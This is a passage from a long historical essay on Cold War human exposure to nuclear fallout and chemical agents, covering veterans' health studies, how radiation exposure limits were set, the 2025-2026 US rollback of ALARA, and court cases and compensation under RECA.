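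The Soviet Army held a much larger exercise on 14 September 1954 near Totskoye, in the southern Urals. A bomber dropped a 40-kiloton bomb, which exploded about 350 metres above the ground, and some 45,000 soldiers fought a mock battle around the site. Within about three hours, units were advancing past the point beneath the explosion. The height of the burst limited local fallout, and the doses were low according to official accounts. But the soldiers had to promise secrecy for 25 years, and no reliable study of their later health seems to exist.

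France held a similar but smaller exercise after its fourth Sahara test, in April 1961. After the bomb exploded with a yield of less than a kiloton, soldiers moved on foot and in vehicles to within several hundred metres of the explosion site. According to parts of an internal military history that French newspapers published in 2010, one aim was to study the weapon's physical and psychological effects on men. The French government maintained that the radiation doses had been very low.

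### Mustard gas and nerve agents

In the chemical trials, researchers deliberately exposed men to see what the agents did to the body. During the Second World War the United States tested mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs, on about 60,000 of its own servicemen. Most had a drop or two on the arm, but about 4,000 had heavier exposures in gas chambers or on contaminated ground. Recruiters offered extra leave and told some sailors they would be testing summer clothing. In the "man-break" tests, men in masks and protective suits returned to the chamber repeatedly until the gas got through and injured them. The military swore the men to secrecy, so many never told their doctors what had happened.

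Researchers chose some subjects by race. The historian Susan Smith has documented tests of whether darker skin resisted mustard gas better, which compared Black, Japanese American and Puerto Rican soldiers with white soldiers. If darker skin had proved more resistant, commanders might have sent soldiers of color into gassed areas first. White soldiers also suffered badly in the tests, so the charge of discrimination rests on how researchers chose their subjects and how the results might have been used.

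In Britain, the chemical weapons laboratory at Porton Down tested nerve agents on servicemen who volunteered for a small payment and some leave. Many believed they were helping research on the common cold. In late April 1953 a volunteer named John Kelly fell into a coma after scientists put 300 milligrams of sarin on cloth covering his arm. He recovered, and the scientists lowered the maximum dose to 200 milligrams. On 6 May they gave that amount to Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, who collapsed and died within the hour.

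The first inquest sat in secret and returned a verdict of misadventure. In 2004 a second inquest jury found that Maddison had been unlawfully killed. The scientists probably did not expect him to die, but they had cut the dose by only a third after seeing another man nearly die nine days earlier.

### The veterans' health

In the late 1970s, a man with leukaemia reported that he had been at Smoky, a large 1957 weapons test in Nevada. The US Centers for Disease Control then traced 3,224 of the participants and in 1980 reported nine leukaemias among them. A later count was ten, compared with 4.0 expected.

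With about four leukaemia cases expected among the men at Smoky, chance alone would produce ten or more about once in 120 times. A chance cluster is more plausible than those odds suggest, because researchers looked at Smoky after learning of one case there, and the United States exploded about 200 bombs in the open. The men had 112 cancers in total, slightly fewer than the 117.5 expected. Leukaemia makes up roughly one in eight of the radiation deaths in ACHRE's risk estimate, so six extra cases would require an average dose of nearly 20 rem. The film badges at Smoky averaged about half a rem. Badges can miss much of a dose, but an error that large across the whole group is hard to believe.

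Larger studies followed. ACHRE reports the first four in the table, while the other three came later.

| Participants | Number of men | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Five American test series, 1985 | 46,186 | No leukaemia excess in any whole series |
| American sailors at the 1958 Pacific tests | 8,554 | Deaths 10% above unexposed veterans; digestive cancer deaths 66 against 44.9 |
| Canadians | 954 | No difference from matched controls |
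| British, 1988 | about 22,000 | 28 leukaemias and myelomas, against 6 in controls |
| Five American series, corrected, 2000 | about 68,000 | Leukaemia deaths 14% above other veterans, possibly by chance |
| Eight American series, 2022 | 114,270 | No clear rise in leukaemia with dose |
| British, followed to 2017 | about 21,000 | Deaths about 2% above controls |

In the 1988 British study, the veterans' rates were only slightly above the national average, but the controls' rates were unusually low, which made the difference look alarming. The study of childhood leukaemia in Utah had the same problem. The gap narrowed in later follow-ups, although leukaemia remained somewhat more common among the British veterans than among the controls. The 1985 American study had worse faults. It included 4,500 men who had never attended a test and left out 15,000 who had, so researchers had to redo it.

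ACHRE calculated that, if the recorded doses are right, about 220,000 men with an average dose of 0.6 rem would suffer roughly 106 extra cancer deaths, on top of the 48,000 expected in a group that size anyway. That is an increase of about 0.2 per cent, far below what any study can detect. The studies' finding of little or no overall excess is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out some deaths caused by the tests.

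Missing dose records weaken both the alarming and the reassuring findings. Only 2,282 of the 17,062 participants in the spring 1953 tests are known to have had their own film badges. The Army gave manoeuvre troops one badge per platoon and observers one per bus. Even the number of men with high doses is uncertain. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) says about 1,200 received more than 5 rem across all the tests, but the head of the Defense Nuclear Agency told Congress in 1994 that about 1,600 had exceeded 5 roentgens at Desert Rock alone.

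Without individual doses, nobody can tell whether the Smoky participants who developed leukaemia were those who received the most radiation. Poor dose estimates also tend to hide a real link between dose and cancer. Comparing all participants with other veterans avoids these problems but is not very sensitive. If the true doses were ten times the recorded ones, total cancer deaths would still rise by only about 2 per cent, though leukaemia would rise more.

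Officials had foreseen the need for records. After the 1946 tests at Bikini, General Groves was reportedly "very much afraid" of claims from the men who had taken part. Yet in 1952 the Army proposed to stop keeping detailed statistics on soldiers' exposures. According to a Defense Department letter, the statistics were originally meant to protect the government if veterans sued. By then the Supreme Court had largely barred service members from suing over injuries in service, which may have made the records seem less necessary.

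### The dispute over British medical records

British nuclear test veterans have been trying to find out whether the government kept the results of blood and urine tests done on them at the time. In March 2024 they threatened to sue, according to The Independent's *Nuclear veterans seek tribunal to resolve legal claims over 'withheld' records*. They said the Ministry of Defence had reclassified the results as scientific data and placed them at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, where veterans could not see them. The ministry had previously said it withheld nothing, and its sources said the establishment's archive held no servicemen's medical records.

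Two years earlier, the journalist Susie Boniface had revealed a database of 28,000 documents about the tests, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Zeci de mii de militari expuși la radiații*. The ministry has since published files from it that mention blood or urine, in *Atomic Weapons Establishment records part 1* and later parts. In 2024 a minister also ordered a search to establish what the testing policy had been between 1952 and 1967, what information officials recorded and what happened to it, according to the government page *UK nuclear testing programme*. Head Topics' *Former UK Minister Admits Lie About Nuclear Test Veteran Blood Samples* reports that the search found some records missing and others destroyed through administrative errors, but this needs confirming because Head Topics is a news aggregator that gets other details of the story wrong.

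In March 2026 the Mirror newspaper disclosed a secret review of fallout readings on Christmas Island, written by government scientists in 2014. The ministry had long relied on a 1993 report to argue that no fallout had reached populated areas. The historians Hill and Hogg write in *What a secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests* that the reviewers called the 1993 report "incomplete and, in some cases, factually inaccurate" and noted readings up to seven times the natural background. They think this is enough to win war pensions, since a veteran only needs to raise a reasonable doubt.

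It is less clear whether the radiation harmed the men's health. A full year at seven times the average natural level would have added only about 1.4 rem, and fallout fades much too quickly to sustain that level for a year. But the readings would not include radiation the men took in by eating contaminated fish, which the 2014 review also mentions.

In September 2026 Tobias Ellwood, a former defence minister, said he had "inadvertently misled" Parliament in 2018 when he said the ministry could find no information about blood testing. He had since learned that doctors had taken samples throughout the armed forces. On 24 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an independent panel under Bishop James Jones, who had led an inquiry into the Hillsborough stadium disaster. WPXI's *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry into Cold War* notes that Britain, unlike the United States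 and France, still has no compensation program specifically for test veterans.

Blood counts might settle some individual cases but probably not the whole dispute. White cells fall noticeably only after a dose of roughly 25 to 50 rem, so a low count soon after a weapons test could be strong evidence of heavy exposure, but a normal count would not rule out a smaller dose. Urine tests could show whether a soldier had swallowed or inhaled radioactive material.

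The investigation will also cover veterans' descendants, many of whom attribute their own illnesses to the tests. A British genetic study in 2022 found no more new mutations in the children of 30 veterans than in those of 30 other servicemen, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect. The panel is due to publish an interim report by October 2027. Alan Owen, a campaigner whose father served on Christmas Island, told the AFP news agency that the surviving veterans are now 88 on average (*UK government launches probe into decades-long nuclear tests*, The Straits Times).

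## How exposure limits were set for other people

The 6 roentgens that American commanders allowed their troops in 1953 derived from limits first written for people who worked with X-rays. Doctors and physicists wrote those early limits in the 1920s and 1930s, mainly for themselves and their colleagues. Once governments began making nuclear bombs, committees from the same professions set limits for plant workers, and officials adapted those limits for soldiers and people living downwind.

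### From tolerance to permission

In 1925 Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist in New York, estimated how much radiation the operators were receiving in several well-run X-ray rooms. None of them seemed to have been harmed. He concluded that a person could tolerate a hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin each month. That dose is about 600 roentgens, so the "tolerance dose" came to 6 roentgens a month, or 0.2 a day. In 1934 an international committee recommended 0.2 a day, while its American counterpart, working from essentially the same evidence, chose 0.1. The wartime bomb project adopted the American figure.

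A tolerance dose was supposed to be harmless, but geneticists had reason to doubt that any dose was. Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and in later experiments mutations rose in proportion to dose, with no sign of a safe level. In the late 1940s the American committee cut its limit to 0.3 roentgen a week, about half the old rate, and began to speak of a "permissible dose". In its 1954 handbook, the committee said that such a dose should not be expected to cause appreciable injury in a person's lifetime. It admitted that some injury was possible and required only that the risk be "readily acceptable to the average individual", but it did not consult the public about what was acceptable.

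People inside the weapons program understood the change. ACHRE quotes a December 1952 study for the Defense Department that said there was "no known tolerance for nuclear radiation", but also no evidence that doses within certain limits had injured anyone. Thomas Shipman of Los Alamos wrote in 1956 that "the only good exposure is zero".

The idea that harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses, became the linear no-threshold model. In its simplest form, the extra risk of cancer is k × D, where D is the dose and k is a constant, usually about 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem. The model predicts about five deaths whether 10,000 people each receive 1 rem or 100,000 people each receive 0.1 rem. Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, argued in 1957 that leukaemia followed this pattern, which extended the concern from future generations to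 the exposed people themselves.

### Who sat on the committees

Medical societies and X-ray equipment makers nominated most members of the first American committee, which began work in 1929. In 1946 it became the National Committee on Radiation Protection and added members from government agencies, including the armed forces and the bomb project, but it remained a private body. The international commission chose its own new members, subject to approval by the International Congress of Radiology.

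The American and international committees shared members. Lauriston Taylor, a physicist at the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the American committee for almost half a century and sat on the international one. Karl Morgan, who ran radiation safety at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, led both committees' work on radioactive material inside the body. Many of the members had worked with radiation themselves and took its dangers seriously, but neither committee had a member who represented uranium miners, downwinders or Pacific islanders.

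President Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council in 1959, partly because the public no longer trusted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to judge the safety of its own nuclear tests. The council included the heads of the health and labor departments, which gave workers a kind of representative. It also included the secretary of defense and the chairman of the AEC, whose organisations carried out the tests.

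### How a committee reached a number

The 1941 limit for radium in the body shows the method at its best. The committee had records of 27 people, many of them women who had painted watch dials with radium and licked their brushes to a point. Those with injuries carried at least 1.2 micrograms, and those with less than 0.5 had no symptoms. The committee chose 0.1 microgram, a fifth of the level below which nobody had symptoms. Robley Evans, the physicist who proposed it, recalled asking the members to pick a level they would be comfortable with if their own wife or daughter were the subject, in an attempt to make them weigh the risk as if they shared it.

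The program's needs had more influence on the limit for plutonium. In 1949, British, Canadian and American scientists agreed on a limit of 0.1 microgram in the body. Los Alamos staff argued that this was needlessly strict and would hamper their work, and early in 1950 the AEC adopted a limit of 0.5 microgram.

Test schedules shaped the limits too. ACHRE reports that in 1951 Los Alamos asked Shields Warren for "official but unpublicized authority" to let AEC test staff receive up to 3.9 roentgens. He agreed but warned that his division did not take excesses lightly. The figure is exactly thirteen weeks' allowance at 0.3 roentgens a week, so the laboratory probably wanted staff to be able to receive three months' allowance at once.

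The British and Canadians urged a limit of 0.9 roentgen a week. The AEC objected that this would make testing in Nevada impractical, even though it would allow 11.7 roentgens over thirteen weeks, nearly four times what the AEC allowed its own workers. The timing of the exposure would explain the objection. A nuclear test delivers most of its dose within hours, so someone who receives 2 roentgens in a morning is within a quarterly limit but far over a weekly one.

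The table gives the main American limits in rem, counting 1 roentgen of gamma rays as 1 rem.

| Date | People covered | Limit, rem |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Radiation workers, later including bomb plants | 0.1 a day (about 30 a year) |
| 1945 | Residents near Trinity, before evacuation | 75 in two weeks |
| 1949 | Plant workers | 0.3 a week (about 15 a year) |
| 1951 | AEC test staff, by special permission | 3.9 |
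| Early 1950s | AEC workers, according to ACHRE | 3 in 13 weeks (12 a year) |
| 1953 | Troops in Nevada | 6 a test series |
| 1953 | Officer volunteers | 10 a test |
| 1955 | Residents near the Nevada site | 3.9 a year |
| 1958 | Plant workers | 5 a year, on average |
| 1960 | Members of the public | 0.5 a year, or 0.17 averaged over a population |

The yearly limit for workers fell to a sixth of its original level over 24 years. Concern about mutations and leukaemia drove most of the fall, since few people who had kept to the old limits were visibly ill. Throughout this period, mines had no enforceable federal limit.

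### Aboriginal people and Pacific islanders

For the Maralinga tests of 1956, British scientists worked out two levels of fallout on the ground. Level A was supposed to cause no observable effect in anyone. At Level B, a few sensitive people might be briefly ill. The scientists also calculated lower levels for Aboriginal people living in traditional ways, who would receive a larger dose from the same fallout because they went barefoot, wore little and slept on the ground.

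The separate radiation limit for Aboriginal people was stricter on paper than the limit for others, but applying it depended on knowing where they were. In May 1957 soldiers found the Milpuddies, an Aboriginal couple with two children, camped beside the crater of a bomb that had exploded the previous October. The British delayed the first Maralinga explosion for about two weeks because of unsuitable weather, then carried it out at the planned site.

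Planners of the 1957 hydrogen bomb tests in the central Pacific assumed that "civilised populations" wore boots and clothes and washed, while "primitive peoples" did not. They also recognised that lightly dressed islanders in boats might come under the fallout. Allowing for these differences was sensible, if insulting. But the planners also accepted that there might be a very slight health hazard, "only to primitive peoples", and did not treat it as a reason to stop. They relied mainly on exploding the bombs high over the sea to keep local fallout low.

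### Residents near the Nevada site

By 1955 the AEC's criteria allowed people living around the Nevada site 3.9 roentgens of external gamma radiation in a year. Workers were allowed the same dose in thirteen weeks, but the residents included infants and pregnant women, wore no radiation badges and were not paid for the risk. Separate evacuation guidelines started in the tens of roentgens.

The AEC estimated that the external dose in St George from shot Harry was below the limit. But the limit did not cover iodine in milk, so the high thyroid doses that Harold Knapp later estimated for some infants could have occurred without the town exceeding it.

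The criteria did affect the tests. In 1955 and 1957, managers repeatedly postponed shots, sometimes for weeks, when forecasts put fallout over towns. The AEC also moved to taller towers and then to balloons, which kept the fireball off the ground. But it seems never to have cancelled a Nevada shot, or moved one elsewhere, over a predicted dose above the 3.9-roentgen limit. The AEC exceeded other limits when they interfered with testing. ACHRE notes that the AEC had capped Nevada explosions at 50 kilotons and exceeded the cap by 10 kilotons in 1953.

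### Iodine-131 guidance, 1961 to 1965

In September 1961 the Federal Radiation Council published guides for iodine-131. They allowed an average thyroid dose of 0.5 rad a year across an exposed group, or 1.5 rads for an individual. The council translated the group average into an intake of 100 picocuries a day. A child who drinks a litre of milk containing that amount each day takes in 36,500 picocuries over a year. If about 30 per cent of it settles in a 2-gram thyroid, the dose is roughly half a rad.

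The Soviet Union resumed open-air testing that same month, and the United States followed in 1962. Iodine in the milk of several American cities approached or exceeded the guide. When Utah officials took cows off pasture that summer, the council objected, explaining that it had written the guides for normal peacetime operations such as running nuclear plants and that they did not apply to fallout.

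In July 1964 the council issued separate guides for emergencies. Officials were to consider action on milk when it would otherwise give individuals 30 rads to the thyroid, or 10 on average across a group. Both doses were twenty times the 1961 figures. If contamination fell with iodine's eight-day half-life, milk would have to start above 60,000 picocuries a litre to reach the 10-rad average. In May 1965 the council added guides for strontium and caesium.

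Critics called this moving the goalposts. The council had a reasonable answer, which was that the two numbers served different purposes. A limit on a planned source can be strict because the operator can design around it. A threshold for throwing away food has to allow for the cost and disruption, including the risk that children go without milk. But nuclear tests were a planned source, and members of the council controlled them. Once the council had exempted fallout from the lower figure, the AEC had no reason under any iodine guide to hold back a test. The council's guidance did not stop or move any tests, and the treaty of August 1963 ended open-air testing by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for other reasons.

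### Acceptable to whom?

Linus Pauling, a chemist, and Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, debated fallout on television in February 1958. Pauling had just given the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Teller compared the danger of worldwide fallout to being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months, and doubted that such small doses did any harm. Pauling multiplied the risk by the world's population and estimated many thousands of deaths and damaged children.

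If the linear model is right, both descriptions can be accurate. A risk of 1 in 100,000 is within the range people often call negligible, and among the 2.9 billion people then alive it means 29,000 deaths. The real disagreement was over the benefits of testing. Teller thought better weapons would prevent wars that might kill millions, while Pauling thought testing made war more likely. Even if Teller was right, many of the 29,000 would have lived in countries that neither asked for American protection nor received it. Hansson's requirement that a risk be part of a system that benefits each exposed person is hard to meet worldwide.

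Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had run a reactor company, tried in 1969 to infer from people's behaviour what risks they accept. He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, smoking, flying and using electricity, and compared them with each activity's benefit in dollars. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they took them voluntarily. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit went with about eight times the risk.

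The cube law has not held up well. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the result depended heavily on his assumptions. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon about thirty activities and technologies. The respondents wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, which supports Starr's general point, but they thought many existing risks were too high. Their answers also depended on how well people understood a risk and how much they dreaded it.

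Inferring consent from statistics has a more basic problem. A woman who stayed in St George through 1953 would count in such data as having accepted the fallout, though officials had not told her about the milk. A uranium miner would count as a volunteer. The official limits of 1958 and 1960 set the public's dose at a tenth of a worker's, far more than a thousandth.

Defenders of the committees reply that someone has to set every limit on behalf of others. Infants can't negotiate, most adults don't know what a rem is, and giving each neighbour a veto would close hospital X-ray departments. I find this convincing, but it only rules out requiring every exposed person to agree to every exposure.

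The case for setting exposure limits for other people is weaker when the agency that wants the test makes the choice, or when exceptions are granted in secret. A committee can set a limit for other people and still publish its reasons, hear objections and include someone the exposed people trust.

### The American revision of 2025 and 2026

The linear model has shaped American rules ever since, as has the international commission's 1959 advice to keep doses "as low as practicable". The wording later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Operators have to stay under the limit and keep reducing doses below it as long as the effort is reasonable.

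President Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) on 23 May 2025. It directs the commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to reconsider the linear model and ALARA on the grounds that they lack a sound scientific basis, and to consider fixed limits instead. The commission was to finish within 18 months.

Artificial intelligence's demand for power is one of the stated reasons. The order names AI among the industries that nuclear energy could supply. In its proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites global competition in AI as a reason for urgency. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, gave the same reason in a radio interview, according to WYSO's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

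On the science, the commission mostly declined to follow the order. The proposal, published in July 2026, keeps the linear model because no accepted alternative exists. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the yearly limit for workers. The proposal therefore keeps the general limits at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for the public, but it drops ALARA.

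*NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) describes the replacement, a "graded approach". Workers would need training above 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem. Below 5 rem, an operator could reject further protection as too expensive. One example of a reasonable cost is $5,200 for each rem avoided. At 5 deaths per 10,000 rem, that is about $10 million for each death prevented, a calculation that itself relies on the linear model. The commission says the industry's benchmarks are generally well above $5,200 per rem, so an operator who adopted that figure could spend less on protection than now.

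Workers could exceed the exposure limit in one year if their total over several years stayed within bounds, and operators could apply case by case for higher public exposure limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) adds that the thresholds for radioactive releases would rise.

The Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories and oversees some experimental reactors, moved earlier and less openly. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported that the department rewrote a set of nuclear safety directives and shared them with companies before the public saw them. On 9 January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed a memo to eliminate ALARA. A week later, a spokesperson told ExchangeMonitor that the standards had not been "removed or modified" (*DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026).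 By July, WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using the principle.

These accounts may be less contradictory than they look. *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2025) quotes a draft of the memo that would have changed the main worker-protection regulation only after a formal rulemaking, but the department could change its internal directives much sooner. *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* (Campbell, Jochim and Noble, 2026) reports that the department's dose limits are unaffected.

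Supporters of the change make two arguments, and the practical one is stronger. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told WYSO that ALARA was a fair idea but in practice forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures, because people disagree about what is reasonable. Nieh compares ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 and a second rule requiring motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable.

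The scientific argument is that low doses may do no harm. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes a report from Idaho National Laboratory, whose researchers found that studies had generally not shown significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly. They recommended keeping the limit for workers at 5 rem and returning the public limit to its 1960 level of 0.5 rem.

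But under the linear model, most studies would be unable to detect such harm, because ten rem would add only about half a percentage point to a roughly 20 per cent risk of dying from solid cancer. Very large studies can do somewhat better. When Richardson and his colleagues looked only at nuclear workers with doses below 0.1 gray, or about 10 rem, the estimated risk per unit of dose went up, though the estimate became less certain.

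Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warns that without ALARA companies would lose an incentive to protect workers and neighbours. The limit alone is not especially safe. Someone who received the full 5 rem every year for 40 years would raise their risk of fatal cancer by about 10 percentage points. Hardly anyone receives close to that much today, and the industry says this won't change, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

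Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer who led the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, argues in the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026) that weakening the rules without new evidence will not achieve the goal of speeding up nuclear power. The commission's draft analysis gives her some support. In it, the commission estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry that spends billions on a single large reactor. That estimate excludes benefits the commission could not quantify, which may include faster design of the small reactors that Nieh hopes will supply data centres.

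## What the harm cost officials and their programs

Governments honoured the people who ran the bomb and missile programs for producing working weapons, and rarely punished them for the injuries those programs caused. Victims who sued the United States mostly lost. Compensation came decades later, usually from a budget other than the program's.

### Three careers

William Penney led Britain's bomb program. He was knighted in 1952, the year of the first British test. He received a seat in the House of Lords in 1967 and the Order of Merit in 1969. He directed the scientific work at Emu Field in 1953, when the wind carried fallout towards Wallatinna. The Australian Royal Commission questioned him about the tests in 1985, but he kept all his honours despite its criticisms.

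Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet program, was named a Hero of Socialist Labour three times. After the first Soviet test in 1949, he received a large cash prize, a house and a car. The state placed his ashes in the Kremlin wall in 1960. Colleagues recalled that he was shaken by a 1955 hydrogen bomb test whose blast killed a soldier and a young girl. In 1958 he asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to call off a test series. Khrushchev refused and, according to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, resented the request. If Sakharov was right, Kurchatov lost some standing because he urged caution, not because of the fallout.

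The US Army brought Wernher von Braun to America in 1945. He became a citizen, directed the centre that designed the Saturn V moon rocket and won the National Medal of Science. Prosecutors in two cases about the Dora camp took evidence from him as a witness, but he was never charged. His only arrest was in March 1944, when the Gestapo held him for about two weeks on suspicion of caring more about space travel than weapons.

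Arthur Rudolph, who had recommended using camp prisoners for the V-2, is an exception. He managed the Saturn V program and retired with honours. In 1984, 41 years after his recommendation, he left the United States at age 77 and gave up his citizenship rather than contest a Justice Department case over his treatment of prisoners.

All these men led programs that worked, so their governments had good reason to honour them. Their careers show only that harm to others did not outweigh success, not that it never counted against anyone.

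### Penalties for delay and failure

In March 1945 James Byrnes, who coordinated the American war economy, warned President Roosevelt in a memo that the atomic bomb project had cost nearly $2 billion. He wrote that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". He did not mention anyone the project might injure in the memo.

Soviet officials had far more to fear. According to one anecdote, Beria based the honours of 1949 on the punishment he had planned for each man if the bomb failed. Those he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those he would have jailed for longest received the Order of Lenin. David Holloway, the historian who tells the story, thinks it may be apocryphal but reflects how people in the project felt. The arrest of a group of leading geologists in 1949 is better documented. The police accused them of hiding deposits of uranium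 and other ores, and more than two dozen received long sentences. The state cleared them in 1954.

Beria's colleagues denounced him in July 1953 and had him shot that December. In denouncing him, they complained that he had been preparing the hydrogen bomb test without their approval, but they did not mention the villages downwind of the first Soviet nuclear test.

Among American officials, Lewis Strauss came closest to suffering political consequences. The Senate rejected him as commerce secretary in 1959 by 49 votes to 46, but the harm at Rongelap had little to do with it. Senators objected mainly to his treatment of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, a disputed power contract and his habit of keeping information from Congress.

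When officials are penalized for delay, they lose more from taking precautions than the program does. In the earlier example of waiting a day for the wind, an official waits if his cost share is above 10 per cent. If he also fears for his job and counts the delay as three times as bad, he waits only if his share is above 30 per cent.

### Why it was so hard to sue

The first obstacle for someone injured by the American government is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many negligence cases in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, with several exceptions. The exception that mattered most in the test cases protects "discretionary" decisions.

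In 1988 the Supreme Court set a two-part test for the discretionary exception. The exception applies only if the employee had a choice rather than a rule to follow, and if that choice was the kind that involves weighing social, economic or political aims. If a written rule requires a monitor to close a road at a certain reading and he ignores it, a driver he lets through can sue. If the agency never wrote the rule because roadblocks would alarm the public, the driver probably can't. An agency with no safety rules can therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that sometimes breaks its rules.

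Soldiers face another barrier because the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service, partly because they already had a separate system of benefits. Stanley Jaffee, who said the Army had ordered him to stand in an open field near a Nevada explosion in 1953, later developed cancer and sued. An appeals court barred his damages claim under *Feres* in 1981.

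Victims could sue the government's contractors instead, but the AEC had promised to cover many of those contractors' liabilities. In 1984 Congress required courts to treat suits against weapons-test contractors as suits against the United States, so the discretionary exception applied to them too. Neighbours of the Rocky Flats plant had more success because their case did not concern testing. They sued its operators, Dow and Rockwell, in 1990 and settled for $375 million in 2016. The government had indemnified both companies.

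### Sheep, downwinders and miners

In the spring of 1953, 11,710 sheep were grazing north and east of the Nevada Test Site, and 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs died. The owners sued in *Bulloch v. United States*. The government argued that it could not be sued over discretionary decisions. In 1955 Judge Sherman Christensen rejected that defence, ruling that the government might be immune for deciding to test but not for carelessness in carrying out the tests. At trial in 1956 he found that the Atomic Energy Commission had been negligent because it had neither warned the herders nor tried to locate the sheep. The owners still lost, because most experts testified that radiation could not have killed the animals.

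The sheep owners went back to court after congressional hearings in 1979, and the same judge set aside his verdict. Christensen (1982), in *Bulloch v. United States*, found that officials had pressed two veterinarians to drop their view that radiation had contributed to the harm to the sheep. One received a "model letter" to sign. The government had also failed to point out experiments at Hanford, where ewes fed iodine-131 bore small, weak or dead lambs much like those in Utah. An AEC staff report put the sheep's external dose at no more than 5 roentgens, although other figures in it implied 30 to 100. A House subcommittee had already accused the AEC of suppressing evidence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*.

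An appeals court reversed Christensen three years later, with two of its seven judges dissenting. The majority opinion in *Bulloch v. United States* (Seth, 1985) found no evidence of fraud. It held that the Hanford data had been public since 1953 and that the owners could have questioned the experts and used the dose data at the first trial. It defined fraud on the court as corrupting the court itself, which did not include withholding evidence from an opponent.

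The majority also responded on the science, arguing that the Hanford ewes had damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes did not. Its other points are weaker. It noted that the losses began before shot Harry, but shot Nancy had already dropped fallout on the herds in March. It also accepted that nobody knew before 1957 about small patches of much heavier fallout, though monitors had found one such patch, at Hot Canyon, in 1945. The cause of the sheep's deaths is still uncertain.

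Nearly 1,200 people joined the downwinders' suit, *Allen v. United States*. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 representative cases and in 1984 ruled for ten of the victims, awarding $2.66 million. Eight of the ten had leukaemia, one had thyroid cancer and one had breast cancer. Jenkins found that the AEC had been negligent in measuring fallout and in failing to warn residents or teach them simple precautions.

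Jenkins also made causation easier to prove. He asked whether fallout had been a substantial factor in each victim's illness, rather than whether it had more likely than not caused it, and left the government to show otherwise. But in 1987 the appeals court held that the planning of the safety program was itself discretionary, so the negligence no longer mattered. Judge Monroe McKay agreed only reluctantly, remarking that two centuries after America got rid of George III, the king could still do no wrong.

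The miners lost even at trial. In *Begay v. United States*, Judge William Copple ruled in 1984 that the decisions not to warn Navajo miners and not to regulate the mines were policy choices covered by the exception. He wrote that their tragedy "cries out for redress", but that Congress would have to provide it. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 1985.

### American compensation

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990, after appellate courts had dismissed such suits, according to the Justice Department's guide to the program, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. Claimants accept a fixed sum in return for not having to prove what caused their illness. A downwinder has to show that she lived in a listed area during the tests and later developed a listed cancer. The text as amended in July 2025, U.S. Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025),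 contains an apology and calls the payments "partial restitution".

Originally, downwinders could get $50,000, people present at the nuclear tests $75,000, and uranium miners $100,000. Under those rules, the government approved 42,594 claims, worth $2.74 billion, and denied 14,479, according to the Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE 03/27/2026* (2026). It denied almost four in ten of the miners' claims it decided.

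The law lapsed in 2024. Congress revived and expanded it in July 2025, with claims due by the end of 2027. On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion under the new rules. It had received over 67,000 claims since the expansion and approved over 14,000.

The table shows when each group became eligible. The weapons-plant workers have their own scheme, which also pays medical costs.

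| Year | Group | Exposure began | Lump sum at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Downwinders in parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona | 1951 | $50,000 |
| 1990 | People present at atmospheric tests | 1945 | $75,000 |
| 1990 | Uranium miners in five states | 1940s | $100,000 |
| 2000 | Uranium millers and ore transporters | 1940s | $100,000 |
| 2000 | Weapons-plant workers | 1940s | $150,000 |
| 2025 | Downwinders in New Mexico | 1945 | $100,000 |
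| 2025 | Downwinders in Idaho and the rest of Utah | 1951 | $100,000 |
| 2025 | Uranium workers employed only after 1971 | 1972 | $100,000 |
| 2025 | People who lived near certain bomb-project waste sites | 1940s | $25,000 or more |

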